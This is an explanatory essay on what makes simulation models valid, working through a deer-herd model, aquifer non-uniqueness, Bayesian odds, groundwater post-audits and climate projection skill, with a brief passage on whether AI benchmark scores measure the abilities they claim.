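# What It Means for a Simulation Model to Be Valid, and How to Tell Whether an AI Evaluation Measures What It Claims

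## Simulation models and the words used to judge them

A simulation model is a computer program that represents some part of the world and calculates how that part changes over time. Engineers use these models to plan factories, ecologists to forecast animal populations, and governments to judge whether a waste site will leak. A model that is good enough to act on is usually called "valid", but scientists disagree about what the word requires. Some hold that a valid model must reproduce the structure of the thing it represents, meaning its parts and the causes that connect them. Others ask only that the output meet stated standards for a stated use. The difference matters because a model can give accurate output for the wrong reasons. Such a model may be good enough for forecasting but mislead a scientist who takes it as evidence of how the world works.

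### A model of a deer herd

Suppose a wildlife agency wants to know how many deer hunters may shoot each year on an island without destroying the herd. The deer and the island they feed on are the target system, the part of the world that the model represents. A very simple model of it has one equation:

N(t+1) = N(t) + r × N(t) × (1 − N(t)/K) − H

Here N(t) is the number of deer in year t and H is the number that hunters shoot. The middle term is natural growth, where r is the yearly growth rate of a small herd with plenty of food and K is the number of deer the island can feed. Growth slows as the herd approaches K. Both r and K are parameters, which stay fixed while the program runs. The input data are the first count of the herd and the hunting quota. With r at 0.5, K at 1,000, a starting herd of 200 and a quota of 30, the herd gains 80 deer in the first year and loses 30, which leaves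 250. The output is the series of yearly herd sizes, which continues with 314 and 391 and eventually levels off near 936.

*Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Military Simulations* (Davis, 1992), a RAND study, separates the "bare model" from its data base. In Davis's example of a falling body, the equation for its height is the bare model, while the strength of gravity and the starting height of 10,000 feet are data. Davis used the word "model" for the two together. The deer example supports this usage, because the outcome depends on the data as well as the equation. A quota of 40 does the herd no lasting harm if the island can feed 1,000 deer, but the same equation and quota lead to extinction if it can feed only 300.

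The equation also leaves out hard winters, disease, and the ages and sexes of the deer. Every model leaves things out, and much of the argument over validity is about which omissions are acceptable.

### The modelling cycle

Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher at Syracuse University, first drew his well-known diagram of model development in 1981 for a US Air Force research centre. *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models* (Sargent 1996) explains the process, which starts with the target system, or "problem entity". Before any programming, an analyst studies this system and writes down the assumptions and equations that make up the conceptual model. A programmer turns these into a computerized model. Experiments with the program then support conclusions about the target system.

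Each side of the loop has its own check. The modeller checks the conceptual model against the target system for conceptual validity, meaning that its theories, assumptions and causal relations are justified for the intended use. Verification compares the program with the conceptual model. Operational validation compares the program's output with the target system to see whether the output is accurate enough for the purpose. Sargent put data validity in the middle because every other check depends on it. Modellers usually go round the loop several times before they have a usable version.

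Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, adapted the diagram for ecology and gave technical definitions of five words that ecologists had been using loosely.

Verification means showing that the program correctly carries out the intended equations or rules. The agency's analyst could set the quota to zero and K to a very large number, then check that the herd grows by half each year, from 200 to 300 to 450. Rykiel warned that some logic errors appear only in circumstances nobody anticipated, and the deer equation contains one, because it gives a herd of minus 30 on an empty island with a quota of 30. Davis treats nonsense results at extreme values as a matter for verification, while Sargent lists extreme-condition tests among the techniques of validation, so the border is less sharp in practice than in the diagram. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation,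 and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, instead reserve the word "verification" for establishing truth, and would call comparing a program with a known exact solution "bench-marking".

Calibration means adjusting the parameters of a running program so that its output agrees better with a data set. The analyst might try different values of r and K until the simulated herd comes close to the rangers' past counts. A close fit may not show that the parameters are right. With r at 0.45 and K at 1,800, the model gives 250, 317 and 404 deer for the first three years, against 250, 314 and 391 with the original values. Few deer counts are exact enough to distinguish the two. Yet the largest quota that the herd can replace each year, r × K / 4, is 125 deer with the original values and about 200 with the new ones. To guard against a misleading fit, some hydrologists calibrate on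 one part of their data and test on the other. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the test typically goes badly and the modellers then adjust the parameters again, so the second part is also used for calibration.

Validation is the disputed word. Rykiel defines validating a model as showing that it performs well enough for its intended use, by standards stated beforehand. The agency might require forecasts within 10 per cent of the next five yearly counts, and declare the model validated if it meets that standard. Sargent advises fixing the required accuracy before building the model, or very soon after starting. Osman Balci, then Sargent's doctoral student, treated validation as a statistical test with two possible errors. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, call these the builder's risk, of rejecting a valid model, and the user's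 risk, of accepting an invalid one. For the agency, the first error would waste some work, but the second could lead to the loss of the island's herd.

Credibility concerns the people who must act on a model's results. Rykiel defines it as enough belief in a model's validity to justify using it for research or decisions; the deer model has it when the agency's director trusts the forecasts enough to sign the quota. How much belief is enough depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The operations researcher Saul Gass argued that confidence therefore belongs to a particular user, not to the model. In *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*, Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen use this point to argue against equating validity with confidence, because a model without a user would then have no validity. Some analysts tried to make the judgement firmer by scoring each aspect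 of a model and adding up the scores. Sargent rejected this practice because the total looks objective although the scores are subjective, nobody knows where to set the pass mark, and a model can pass with a defect that needs correcting. He also feared that people would trust a high total too much, or use it to argue that one model was better than another.

Qualification, the last of Rykiel's terms, means repeating the operational check on new cases to find out how widely a validated model applies. If the deer model fails on a second, colder island, the agency restricts its use to the first. In Rykiel's account, the earlier validation still stands because it covered only the conditions on the first island.

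### Two answers from the 1960s

These definitions came late. Sargent and Balci looked through most of the papers from the simulation conferences of 1968 and 1969 and found almost none that mentioned verification or validation. Writers who used the words often swapped them. *Verification of Computer Simulation Models* (1967), by Thomas Naylor and J. M. Finger, one of the most cited articles of the period, is about what modellers now call validation.

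Naylor and Finger wrote that to validate a model "means to prove the model to be true", a sentence that Lane (1995), in *The Folding Star*, treats as a key statement of its period. Naylor and Finger's method had three stages, each from a different school of thought about science. In the first, from rationalism, the modeller shows that the model follows logically from clearly stated assumptions. In the second, from empiricism, the modeller tests those assumptions against data wherever possible. In the third, the modeller tests the model's predictions, which are all that matter in "positive economics", whatever the model's mechanism. For the deer, the modeller would first state that crowding slows growth, then compare birth rates in crowded and sparse years, and finally compare the model's forecasts with new counts.

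Naylor and Finger held that the final decision must rest on the model's predictions. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, since a false model can predict correctly. The second stage gives some protection, but only for assumptions that can be tested separately, and many assumptions in a large model cannot.

Jay Forrester had already given a very different answer in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), the founding book of system dynamics, a method that represents companies and other social systems as networks of feedback loops. He wrote that "validity, as an abstract concept divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning". In the same passage, quoted at greater length in Sterman's *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (1983), he calls a model sound if it does what its users expect of it. He also denied that any test could be entirely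 objective, because somebody must first judge, without proof, that the test and its goals are acceptable.

Forrester still required modellers to consider how a model works inside, as Sommer (1981) shows in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*. For Forrester, a model's purpose was to improve a real system, so its final test was whether the system improved after people followed its recommendations. But that result arrives too late to guide the recommendations, and other causes may have produced the improvement. In the meantime, a modeller had to examine both the model's structure and its behaviour, and a match in behaviour counted only if the structure was sound. Forrester's reason was that a modeller could assemble any number of mechanisms that produce the same curve but bear no resemblance to the real system.

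Sommer objects to Forrester's evidence for a model's structure. Forrester drew it largely from the experience of people who knew the system, which the modeller had already used to build the model. If a ranger tells the modeller that food limits the herd, for example, hearing it from the ranger again does not confirm it. This is a fair objection to Forrester's procedure, but it does not refute the definition of validity by purpose, because a modeller who uses that definition can still collect independent measurements.

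In practice, the two positions differ most on whether a model can be valid for one use and invalid for another. If validation is proof of truth, a single verdict holds for every use. On Forrester's view, the deer model may be valid for setting next year's quota but invalid for deciding whether food or disease keeps the herd in check.

### Models in public decisions

While simulation stayed mostly inside companies and laboratories, this disagreement did little harm. Sargent and Balci's 1980 bibliography lists 22 publications on validation up to 1970 and 103 from the following decade. Government was one reason for the rise. In 1974 the US Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office, to check whether the computer models federal agencies used were correct. Simulation models had helped shape the "Project Independence Blueprint", the government's plan for energy independence during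 the energy crisis, and Congress wanted to know how far to trust them. The auditors published guidelines for evaluating models in 1979. Oren (1981) named environmental studies and programmes for managing nuclear fuel waste among the large projects that strained the usual modelling methods.

By the 1990s, models informed decisions about the climate's response to rising carbon dioxide, oil reserves in ecologically sensitive areas, and the spread of toxic and radioactive substances from proposed waste sites. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the law may oblige regulators to establish that such models are trustworthy. Regulators then need a definition of validity, and the available definitions tended to treat it as a matter of truth. The US Department of Energy required that a model reflect "the behavior of the real world". The International Atomic Energy Agency also required a good representation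 of the "actual processes" in the real system. The planners of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada said that the most common way to validate a model was to compare its computed results with field tests, laboratory tests and similar natural sites. Such a comparison can show that the outputs agree, but not that the processes in the model are the real ones, and Oreskes and colleagues concluded that validation in that sense is impossible for a natural system.

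The long time span makes the regulator's position worse. The wildlife agency can count its deer next year and correct the quota. A repository has to stay safe for much longer than any record of measurements, and an input error too small to disturb the fit to past data can become large over that period. Forrester's final test is useless here, since it requires following the advice and seeing whether things improve. There was also pressure to reach a favourable answer. Oreskes and colleagues cite one group of scientists who defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations, which presupposes that the model will pass.

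People who test artificial intelligence face a similar gap between good output and the claim they want to base on it. An AI evaluation is a procedure in which someone observes an AI system on chosen tasks to support a claim about the system. A benchmark, in this field, is an AI evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Suppose a system solves 95 of 100 school mathematics problems, and its developers conclude that it can reason mathematically. It may have worked out each answer, or it may have met close copies of the problems during training, and the score would be 95 either way. The difference may not matter to a company that needs answers to more problems of the same kind, but an engineer who plans to give the system an unfamiliar problem has to ask whether the score shows the ability the developers named or only success on those hundred tasks.

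## The argument that no model of a natural system can be validated

The earth scientists Naomi Oreskes and Kenneth Belitz and the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette concluded in *Science* in February 1994 that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of any natural system, not just nuclear waste models. They combined old points from the philosophy of science with examples from hydrology and geochemistry. They rejected "verified", which for them meant proved true, but would allow the weaker word "valid" for a program that is consistent and has no detectable flaws. A well-debugged groundwater program might be valid in this sense and still give wrong results for a particular valley, because the results also depend on the input data.

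### Open systems and extra assumptions

The argument starts from the logical point that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the answer. Arithmetic is closed in this sense, but ordinary plans are not. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty and concludes that the promise was false. The visitor later learns that the author's mother had died. The author had made the promise honestly but had not listed everything that could change the plan.

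A groundwater model is open in several ways. It needs values for properties such as hydraulic conductivity, which is how easily water passes through the ground. Hydrologists usually measure these properties over much shorter distances than the blocks of ground in the model, which may be metres or kilometres across, and nobody knows exactly how the small-scale values relate to the large-scale ones. More drilling would not solve the problem, because closely spaced boreholes can change the flow they are meant to measure. Hydrologists would have to dig up the whole region to know every value perfectly. The equations also average over the tiny gaps in the rock, so the water speed in the model never matches the speeds inside the gaps.

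Measurements bring in their own assumptions. Geochemists often assume that water and rock have reached chemical equilibrium, because data on reaction rates are missing, although many rocks contain evidence that they have not. Philosophers call such premises auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of these hypotheses. Oreskes gives a famous case in a later book chapter, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. If the earth moves round the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. After Copernicus proposed his theory, astronomers looked for this shift, failed to find it, and in many cases rejected the theory. They wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough, and their instruments good enough, for the shift to show.

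But some parts of a model are much less doubtful than others. The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues made this point in a 1992 exchange, reviewed in Andréassian's *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (2023). Groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody expects to see refuted, and on Darcy's law, a rule relating the flow of water to differences in its level, which fails only in a few special cases. The serious doubts are about the model's parameters and geometry. A model with one wrong parameter is still not true, so this point does not show that a model can be verified, but it does affect how much anyone should distrust one.

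### Two aquifers with the same water levels

A successful prediction creates what Oreskes and colleagues consider a worse difficulty, because more than one model can produce the same output. Philosophers call this underdetermination and modellers call it non-uniqueness. A simple aquifer, or water-bearing layer of ground, shows how it arises. Suppose the aquifer lies between two parallel rivers that stand at the same level, a distance L apart. Rain soaks in at a steady rate R. The transmissivity T measures how readily the layer carries water sideways. Darcy's law and the conservation of mass then give the height of the underground water above the rivers at a distance x from one of them:

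h(x) = R × x × (L − x) / (2 × T)

If the rivers are 2,000 metres apart, R is half a millimetre a day and T is 100 square metres a day, the water midway between them stands 2.5 metres above the rivers. If R and T both double, every water level stays the same, because the height depends only on their ratio. Yet twice as much water flows into the rivers, and a pollutant travelling with the water reaches them in half the time. An analyst with only well levels could not tell which aquifer was the real one, however many wells there were.

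The same sums show how errors can cancel. If the smaller values are the true ones, an analyst who uses the larger ones has made two serious mistakes and still gets a perfect fit. Oreskes and colleagues add that the modeller often cannot tell that this has happened. The same problem arises in models of real aquifers. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, drew on work in South Dakota, New Mexico and California to argue that calibration does not lead to a unique solution.

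Adding detail to a model may not help to validate it. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox", in which a model that includes more of the real processes is harder to test, because each new parameter raises questions about how to measure it and how it is linked to the others. In a 1973 analysis of models that track radioactive substances through ecosystems, O'Neill found that adding variables reduced the bias from any one of them, but the measurement errors accumulated and made the predictions less certain.

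### What a match proves

A modeller may reason that if the model is true, the wells will show certain levels, and that because they do show those levels, the model is true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. In the rain example, a visitor would make the same mistake by finding the author at home revising the paper and concluding that it must be raining. The sun may be shining, and the author may have stayed home because he or she decided the paper was important. A successful prediction therefore cannot show that everything in the model is right, although a failed one does show that something in it is wrong.

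The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had argued that science should aim for empirical adequacy, meaning agreement with what people can observe, rather than truth. Oreskes and colleagues called the agreement of a calibrated model "forced empirical adequacy", because modellers keep readjusting the model to fit new data. If the wildlife agency had to choose new values of r and K after every deer count, the model would always agree with past counts, but that agreement would be a poor reason to trust the next forecast. Oreskes later wrote that this kind of calibration makes a model impossible to refute. Ancient and medieval astronomers who followed Ptolemy wrongly put the earth at the centre of the planets' orbits and added small circles to the orbits until they fitted the observations. For decades, their predictions were better than those of the Copernican system.

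A match between a model's predictions and observations can confirm a hypothesis, in the sense of making it more probable. On this account, confirmation is always partial and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. But scientists working on nuclear waste had argued that testing a model under conditions that did not matter for the regulations was wasteful and might lead people to reject a model that was adequate for its task. Oreskes and colleagues conceded that this might sometimes happen, but thought that tests in different settings gave important support to a model's basic conception or showed where it stopped working.

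They also accepted that their reasoning rules out verifying any scientific hypothesis, so it does not show that simulation models are harder to verify than other theories. They extended their conclusion to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models in a single sentence, without a separate argument.

### The odds between two models

Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much a match is worth. For two rival models A and B and some data D, Bayes' rule says:

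P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B given the data. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before the data. The last is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each model.

Let A be the aquifer with the smaller values and B the one with the larger values. Suppose rainfall records make A three times as probable as B before anyone looks at a well. Both would produce the same well levels, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of A to B remain 3 to 1, even after measurements from a thousand more wells. Then a hydrologist measures the flow of groundwater into one river and gets a result that is ten times as probable under B. The odds become 3 × 1/10, or 3 to 10, so B is now more probable than A.

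So underdetermination depends on the available data. Oreskes and colleagues wrote that scientists can choose between empirically equivalent models only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or personal preference. This is true of models that match on every possible observation, but the two aquifers match only in their water levels. One of the article's own examples supports limiting the claim in this way. Related fossil animals in Africa and South America fitted equally well with the theory that the continents had drifted apart and the theory that land bridges had once joined them. Geologists later found other evidence that settled the question.

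Bayes' rule also makes the idea of "forced" adequacy more exact. Suppose a model has enough adjustable parameters to fit any of ten patterns of well levels, all equally probable before calibration. The model then gave the observed pattern a probability of only 0.1. If a rival with fixed parameters gave that pattern a probability of 0.8, the observation multiplies the odds in the rival's favor by eight, even if both models fit the data equally well after calibration.

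These probabilities are hard to work out for a real aquifer, and the usual shortcuts are unreliable. *Evaluating model structure adequacy* (Foglia, Mehl and colleagues, 2013) rated alternative models of the groundwater in a Swiss valley with standard statistical criteria, which reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. The more accurate models did not consistently score better. Another approach, Bayesian model averaging, is to keep several models and weight each by its posterior probability. *Comparing Physics‐Based, Conceptual and Machine‐Learning Models to Predict Groundwater Levels by BMA* (Wöhling, Delgadillo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three kinds of model.

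### Checking old groundwater forecasts

The logical argument shows that a model with a good fit could fail, but not how often. Hydrologists have some evidence on that from post-audits, which compare old predictions with later events. Oreskes and colleagues cite Anderson and Woessner's 1992 review of five post-audits, in which no model had accurately predicted the future. In several cases, the modellers had calibrated on short records that did not cover the range of conditions possible in the system.

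*Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (Konikow, 1986) audits a model of two river basins in central Arizona. Its builder had calibrated it on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to predict how water levels would change over the next ten years. Konikow compared the predictions with measurements from 77 wells. The predicted changes correlated poorly with the real ones, and the predicted falls were too large by an average of 73 feet. People had pumped much less water than the modeller assumed, which was enough to explain the average error. But the wells with the worst predictions were not where the pumping estimates were furthest off, so the model probably had other faults too. Konikow suggested that these may have included treating a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional or leaving out the sinking of the land.

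A 1965 model of the Blue River Basin failed in a different way. According to the US Geological Survey report *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, the model seems to have underestimated how much of the pumped water would come from streams. There had been little pumping when the modellers calibrated it, so their data hardly showed the effect of heavy pumping on streams. Models with very different assumptions about the streams would have fitted those data about equally well.

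Five studies are too few to give a failure rate, and they may not be typical, since few modellers go back to check their predictions. A more recent study, *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023), describes a success. Engineers had used a model in designing a Danish motorway to predict how much water they would have to pump out to lower the shallow groundwater, and the real volumes were close to the prediction. However, the original modellers had underestimated the uncertainty.

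### Five decades of climate projections

Climate modellers face the Arizona problem on a larger scale. Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which physics cannot predict. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), designed a test that separates errors in the physics from errors in the assumed emissions. They collected projections of the world's average surface temperature and compared each with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They did not rely on simulations of the past, because modellers may have used past temperatures to tune their parameters. The main analysis covers 17 projections dating from 1970 to 2001.

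They first compared the rate of warming over time. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 passed, while four showed too much warming and three too little. Then they compared warming with radiative forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Their measure was:

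implied warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling is 1.85°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. For example, the middle scenario published by James Hansen's group at NASA in 1988 overestimated the later warming by about 54 per cent, mostly because it assumed too much forcing, especially from methane and halocarbons. But its relation between forcing and warming was consistent with observations.

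Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below 0. The average was 0.69 on both measures, but some projections scored very differently on the two.

| Projection | Skill: warming over time | Skill: warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
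| Hansen's middle scenario, 1988 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Mitchell's temperature forecast was the second best, partly because two errors cancelled. Mitchell assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and makes the warming too strong. Mitchell also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Several other 1970s models combined the same errors, including the one behind Wallace Broecker's 1975 forecast, which he later discussed in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017). Oreskes and colleagues had warned that cancelling errors often go unnoticed. Climate scientists could detect these because they had estimates of the forcing as well as the temperature, much as a measurement of river flow would distinguish between the two aquifers.

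In a post on the study, the climate science website RealClimate (2019) concluded that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons", though it called the accuracy of Sawyer's early projection somewhat fortuitous. Deducing that the models are right from their overall success would affirm the consequent, but as a judgement of probability the conclusion is well supported, because rival forecasts did badly. In the early 1970s many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, and anyone who forecast no change would have been wrong. However, the 17 projections are not all independent tests, since three are scenarios run on Hansen's one model. They also concern only the global average temperature, so the match would equally support two models that agree on it but disagree about clouds or rainfall.

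The result does count against a broader claim in the later chapter, where Oreskes wrote that all the available evidence suggested long-term forecasts were likely to be wrong. She gave climate change as the most obvious question that called for such forecasts, yet most of the forecasts of average temperature over several decades were about right.

### The quarrel over "validate" and "confirm"

The argument had an immediate effect on vocabulary. Konikow and Bredehoeft wanted hydrologists to give up "validation" and "verification" and use plainer terms such as "history matching". In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (February 1993), the US Geological Survey told its staff to adopt their terms, but admitted that changing the words does not change how much confidence a model deserves. Bredehoeft and Konikow explained in *Ground-water models* (1993) that the public takes a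 validated model to be correct, whatever caveats the modellers attach. In *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (1998), Oreskes proposed "evaluation", arguing that calling a model validated does not make it valid. By 2007, when the National Research Council published *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making*, "evaluation" had become the usual term in that field.

Rykiel thought that opponents of "validation" confused it with certainty, when it requires only a degree of belief. They usually argue that a valid model must be true, and that scientists can never be certain of the truth. Rykiel also saw no gain in switching to "confirmation", because the dictionary lists "confirm", "corroborate", "validate" and "verify" as synonyms.

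The point about synonyms is fair, and it is a reason to doubt that a new word would prevent misunderstanding. So is an episode that Oreskes describes, in which local officials trusted a forecast too much, though their confidence did not depend on anyone calling it "validated". In 1997 the US National Weather Service issued two estimates of how high the Red River would rise at Grand Forks, North Dakota, 47.5 and 49 feet, with disclaimers. The officials treated the figures as facts, and the town prepared for at most 51 feet. The river reached 54 feet and caused more than a billion dollars in damage.

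Rykiel's charge about certainty is weaker. Oreskes and colleagues say themselves that validation need not mean truth, and they define confirmation as a matter of degree, which is a technical definition just as Rykiel's definition of validation is. The two sides are close on the substance. Rykiel cites their article for the point that comparing output with data cannot establish a model's scientific content, and describes theoretical validity as always provisional. They differ over whether it is safe to give a model a yes-or-no verdict. Rykiel thinks it is, once the modeller has stated the criteria. Oreskes and colleagues doubt that the criteria are always justified. They also fear that affirmative words encourage modellers to report success, and they had never seen a paper in which modellers wrote that the data invalidated their model.

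### Models with assumptions that nobody believes

Some philosophers of science object to the idea of confirming a model. On one view, a model is an object or a structure, so it cannot be true or false. If a model is instead a complicated hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues treat it, modellers usually know from the start that it is false. The aquifer model assumes perfectly uniform ground and perfectly steady rain, and no number of well readings could make it probable that the ground between the rivers is perfectly uniform.

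Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data. The calculation for the two aquifers avoids this problem only if A and B each stand for a weaker claim than the whole model, such as that the real rates of recharge and flow are close to one pair of values and not the other.

The case against verification survives this objection, since nobody can prove that a model is true when everyone knows it is false. But the objection does damage the remedy that Oreskes and colleagues offered, which was to confirm models instead. They came close to the point themselves when they discussed the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's description of a model as "a work of fiction", in which some properties belong to the real object and others are there for convenience. But they still spoke of confirming models, and a user who hears that observations have confirmed a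 model may go on to trust all of its results. The critics would rather test a narrower claim, for example that one doubtful assumption is roughly true, or that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. For the aquifer, the well levels support a claim about the ratio of R to T. That is enough to predict that a lasting 20 per cent increase in recharge would raise the water level midway between the rivers from 2.5 to 3 metres above them, because both versions of the model predict the same rise. The ratio doesn't help predict when the pollutant will arrive.

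## Validity as meeting stated criteria for a stated purpose

Under Rykiel's definition, a model is valid for a stated use if it meets the stated standards for that use. An aquifer model can therefore be valid for predicting water levels but not for predicting when a pollutant will arrive. A valid model does not have to be true, and a better one may exist.

### Purpose, criteria and context of use

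Rykiel asks anyone validating a model to state its purpose, the criteria it must meet, and the context in which it will operate. Ecologists seldom stated the criteria or the context. Many wrote that they would validate a model by comparing it with field data, without saying how close the match had to be, or simply invited the reader to agree that the model had done a reasonable job. In *Testing and validating environmental models*, Kirchner, Hooper and colleagues (1996) also criticized vague claims of "acceptable" agreement, which give users no basis for choosing between models.

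The deer model's purpose is to set yearly quotas, and the criterion is the agency's 10 per cent limit on forecast errors. The context of use is harder to write down. It includes the assumptions that no new disease reaches the island, that hunters keep to the quota and that the rangers go on counting the same way. Rykiel admits that nobody can list every assumption behind a complex ecological model, especially those that any ecologist would take for granted.

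A criterion can be too strict. In 1977 Mankin and three colleagues proposed that everything a valid ecosystem model does must correspond to something the real ecosystem does. They concluded that no model could pass, and suggested judging models by their usefulness instead. Rykiel thinks a criterion that no model can meet is not a fair test. He also allows the criteria to change as a model develops, which he thinks is common in research. This is more questionable, because if the agency found errors of 14 per cent and then relaxed its limit to 15, the model would pass whatever its quality. Passing would be evidence of validity only if the model also met the new limit with later counts.

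Some models need no validation. A biologist may write a deer model just to find out what would happen if crowding reduced births instead of survival, with no particular herd in mind. Rykiel calls validation unnecessary when the main aim is to organize knowledge or develop theory. He also thinks modellers need not test their own models, since other scientists can do it.

### Output, theory and data

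In Rykiel's scheme, operational validation is the engineer's part of validation and concerns only the model's output. Rykiel accepts that a model may pass even if parts of it are scientifically wrong.

Data validation checks the measurements. Rykiel describes the model and the data as two moving targets that the modeller tries to lay over each other. He cites a case from the ecologist C. S. Holling in which a team spent two months re-analysing a model before finding that the model was not at fault and they had misinterpreted the data. If the rangers switched from counting deer on foot to counting from a helicopter, they might find 200 more, and the agency could easily blame the model for the difference.

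Conceptual validity concerns the theory in the model. A modeller can justify a representation known to be false if it suits the intended use. For instance, the deer equation treats a fawn and an old stag as identical, which the modeller might defend by pointing out that the mix of ages on the island hardly changes.

Rykiel holds that modellers can validate a model's operation and its data but not its theory. They can check whether a forecast falls within 10 per cent of the count or whether a survey meets a quality standard, but they have no comparable check for the theory. Output that matches observations supports the theory without proving it. Some theoretical quantities also cannot be observed, such as the population-model coefficients for how strongly one species holds back another. A failed test does not refute the whole theory either, because a large simulation contains too many assumptions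 for one result to prove them all wrong. The ecologist Hal Caswell had already argued in 1976 that the same model could succeed as a predictor and fail as a theory.

This seems to conflict with another statement by Rykiel, who follows Sargent in counting a model as validated only when it meets its design criteria for operation, concept and data. If nobody can validate the theory, no model should ever qualify. The two statements are compatible only if the conceptual criterion requires the theory to be well justified, not true. A panel of deer biologists could then decide whether the modeller had defended the assumption about ages well enough for setting quotas, without deciding whether the equation describes how herds really grow.

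### Weak tests and strict ones

Rykiel lists thirteen kinds of test, many of them from Sargent. Tsang's *A Broad View of Model Validation* (1989) had already recommended much of the same list to people who model nuclear waste sites. A bad model could pass some of these tests much more easily than others.

To check face validity, the modeller asks knowledgeable people whether the model and its behaviour look reasonable. This can catch a gross mistake with little effort. But people tend to find familiar things reasonable, and Rykiel observes that some ecological models have high face validity because they are old and widely used. If every ranger believes that food limits the herd, a model built on that belief will look right to all of them even if the real limit is disease.

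In a Turing test, the same people try to tell the model's output from real records. The analyst might give the rangers ten pairs of graphs, each with one real herd and one simulated herd. If they pick out the real one about half the time, they are doing no better than chance. The result depends on how skilled the judges are and on what the graphs show. Rykiel points out that authors who print simulated and observed curves together and ask readers to notice the resemblance are running an unsupervised Turing test. Kirchner and colleagues showed that such plots reveal little about what is wrong with a model.

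Data-splitting, which means calibrating the model on one part of the record and testing it on the rest, is stricter as long as the modeller does not readjust the model after the test. Even then, the two parts may be too alike to expose the model's flaws. If the island had mild winters for thirty years, a deer model that ignores winter would do well on both parts of the record and fail in the first hard winter.

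In an extreme-condition test, the modeller deliberately goes outside the record, running the program with unlikely combinations of values and checking that the output stays plausible. With r at 0.5 and K at 1,000, the deer equation takes a herd of 3,000 to exactly zero in one year without any hunting. Overcrowded deer do starve, but it is hard to believe that none would survive. The modeller can find this fault without any new counts. Passing the test shows only that a model's behaviour stays within reasonable bounds, and many wrong models would also pass.

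In Rykiel's view, prediction gives the strongest evidence when the modeller produces the output before anyone has collected the data, because nobody can then adjust the model, even unconsciously, to fit them. The forecast still has to be one that a poor model would get wrong. Once the herd has settled near 936 under a quota of 30, the deer model predicts 936 for next year, but so does a forecast of no change. Kirchner and colleagues therefore want modellers to compare their results with an explicit alternative. They also recommend experiments that create conditions unlike those in the historical record. If the agency raised the quota to 80, the deer model would predict 886, 856 and 838 deer over the next three years, while the no-change forecast would stay at 936, so the counts could favour one over the other.

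Kirchner and colleagues add that even a 10 per cent chance of passing an invalid model can make a test too weak to convince a sceptic. Suppose a sceptic gives the deer model a 10 per cent chance of being valid, and a valid model always passes. Out of 100 such models, 10 valid ones pass, but so do 9 of the 90 invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should then give a model that passes a 10 in 19 chance of being valid, or about 53 per cent. If only 1 per cent of invalid models passed, that chance would be about 92 per cent.

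### A forest model and a volcano

Rykiel uses Mount St Helens, the volcano in Washington State that erupted in 1980, to explain the context of use. An ecologist might model how the mountain's vegetation changes over time and leave out eruptions. The model would assume that soil, seeds and older plants are already present, so it would not apply to primary succession, in which plants colonize bare new ground after an eruption. The ecologist could validate the model only for years without eruptions, and its failure on fresh ash would not count against that validation.

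When a model fails a test, Rykiel gives the modeller four options: recalibrate it, change its structure, restrict its use to conditions where it passes, or declare it invalid. When a model fails during qualification, as the deer model did on the colder island, the modeller restricts its use. Similarly, a forest manager who plans to log the undisturbed slopes can keep using the vegetation model after it has failed on the ash.

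This is reasonable for a volcano, because anyone can see whether it has erupted. It works less well when users cannot tell in advance whether the model applies. If the deer model fails in hard winters, the modeller may restrict it to mild ones, but the agency sets the quota in autumn, before it knows how hard the winter will be. A modeller could also keep narrowing the domain after each failure until only the successes remained. Rykiel's distinction between restricting a model and invalidating it depends on a judgement about whether the failed test was essential to the model's usefulness.

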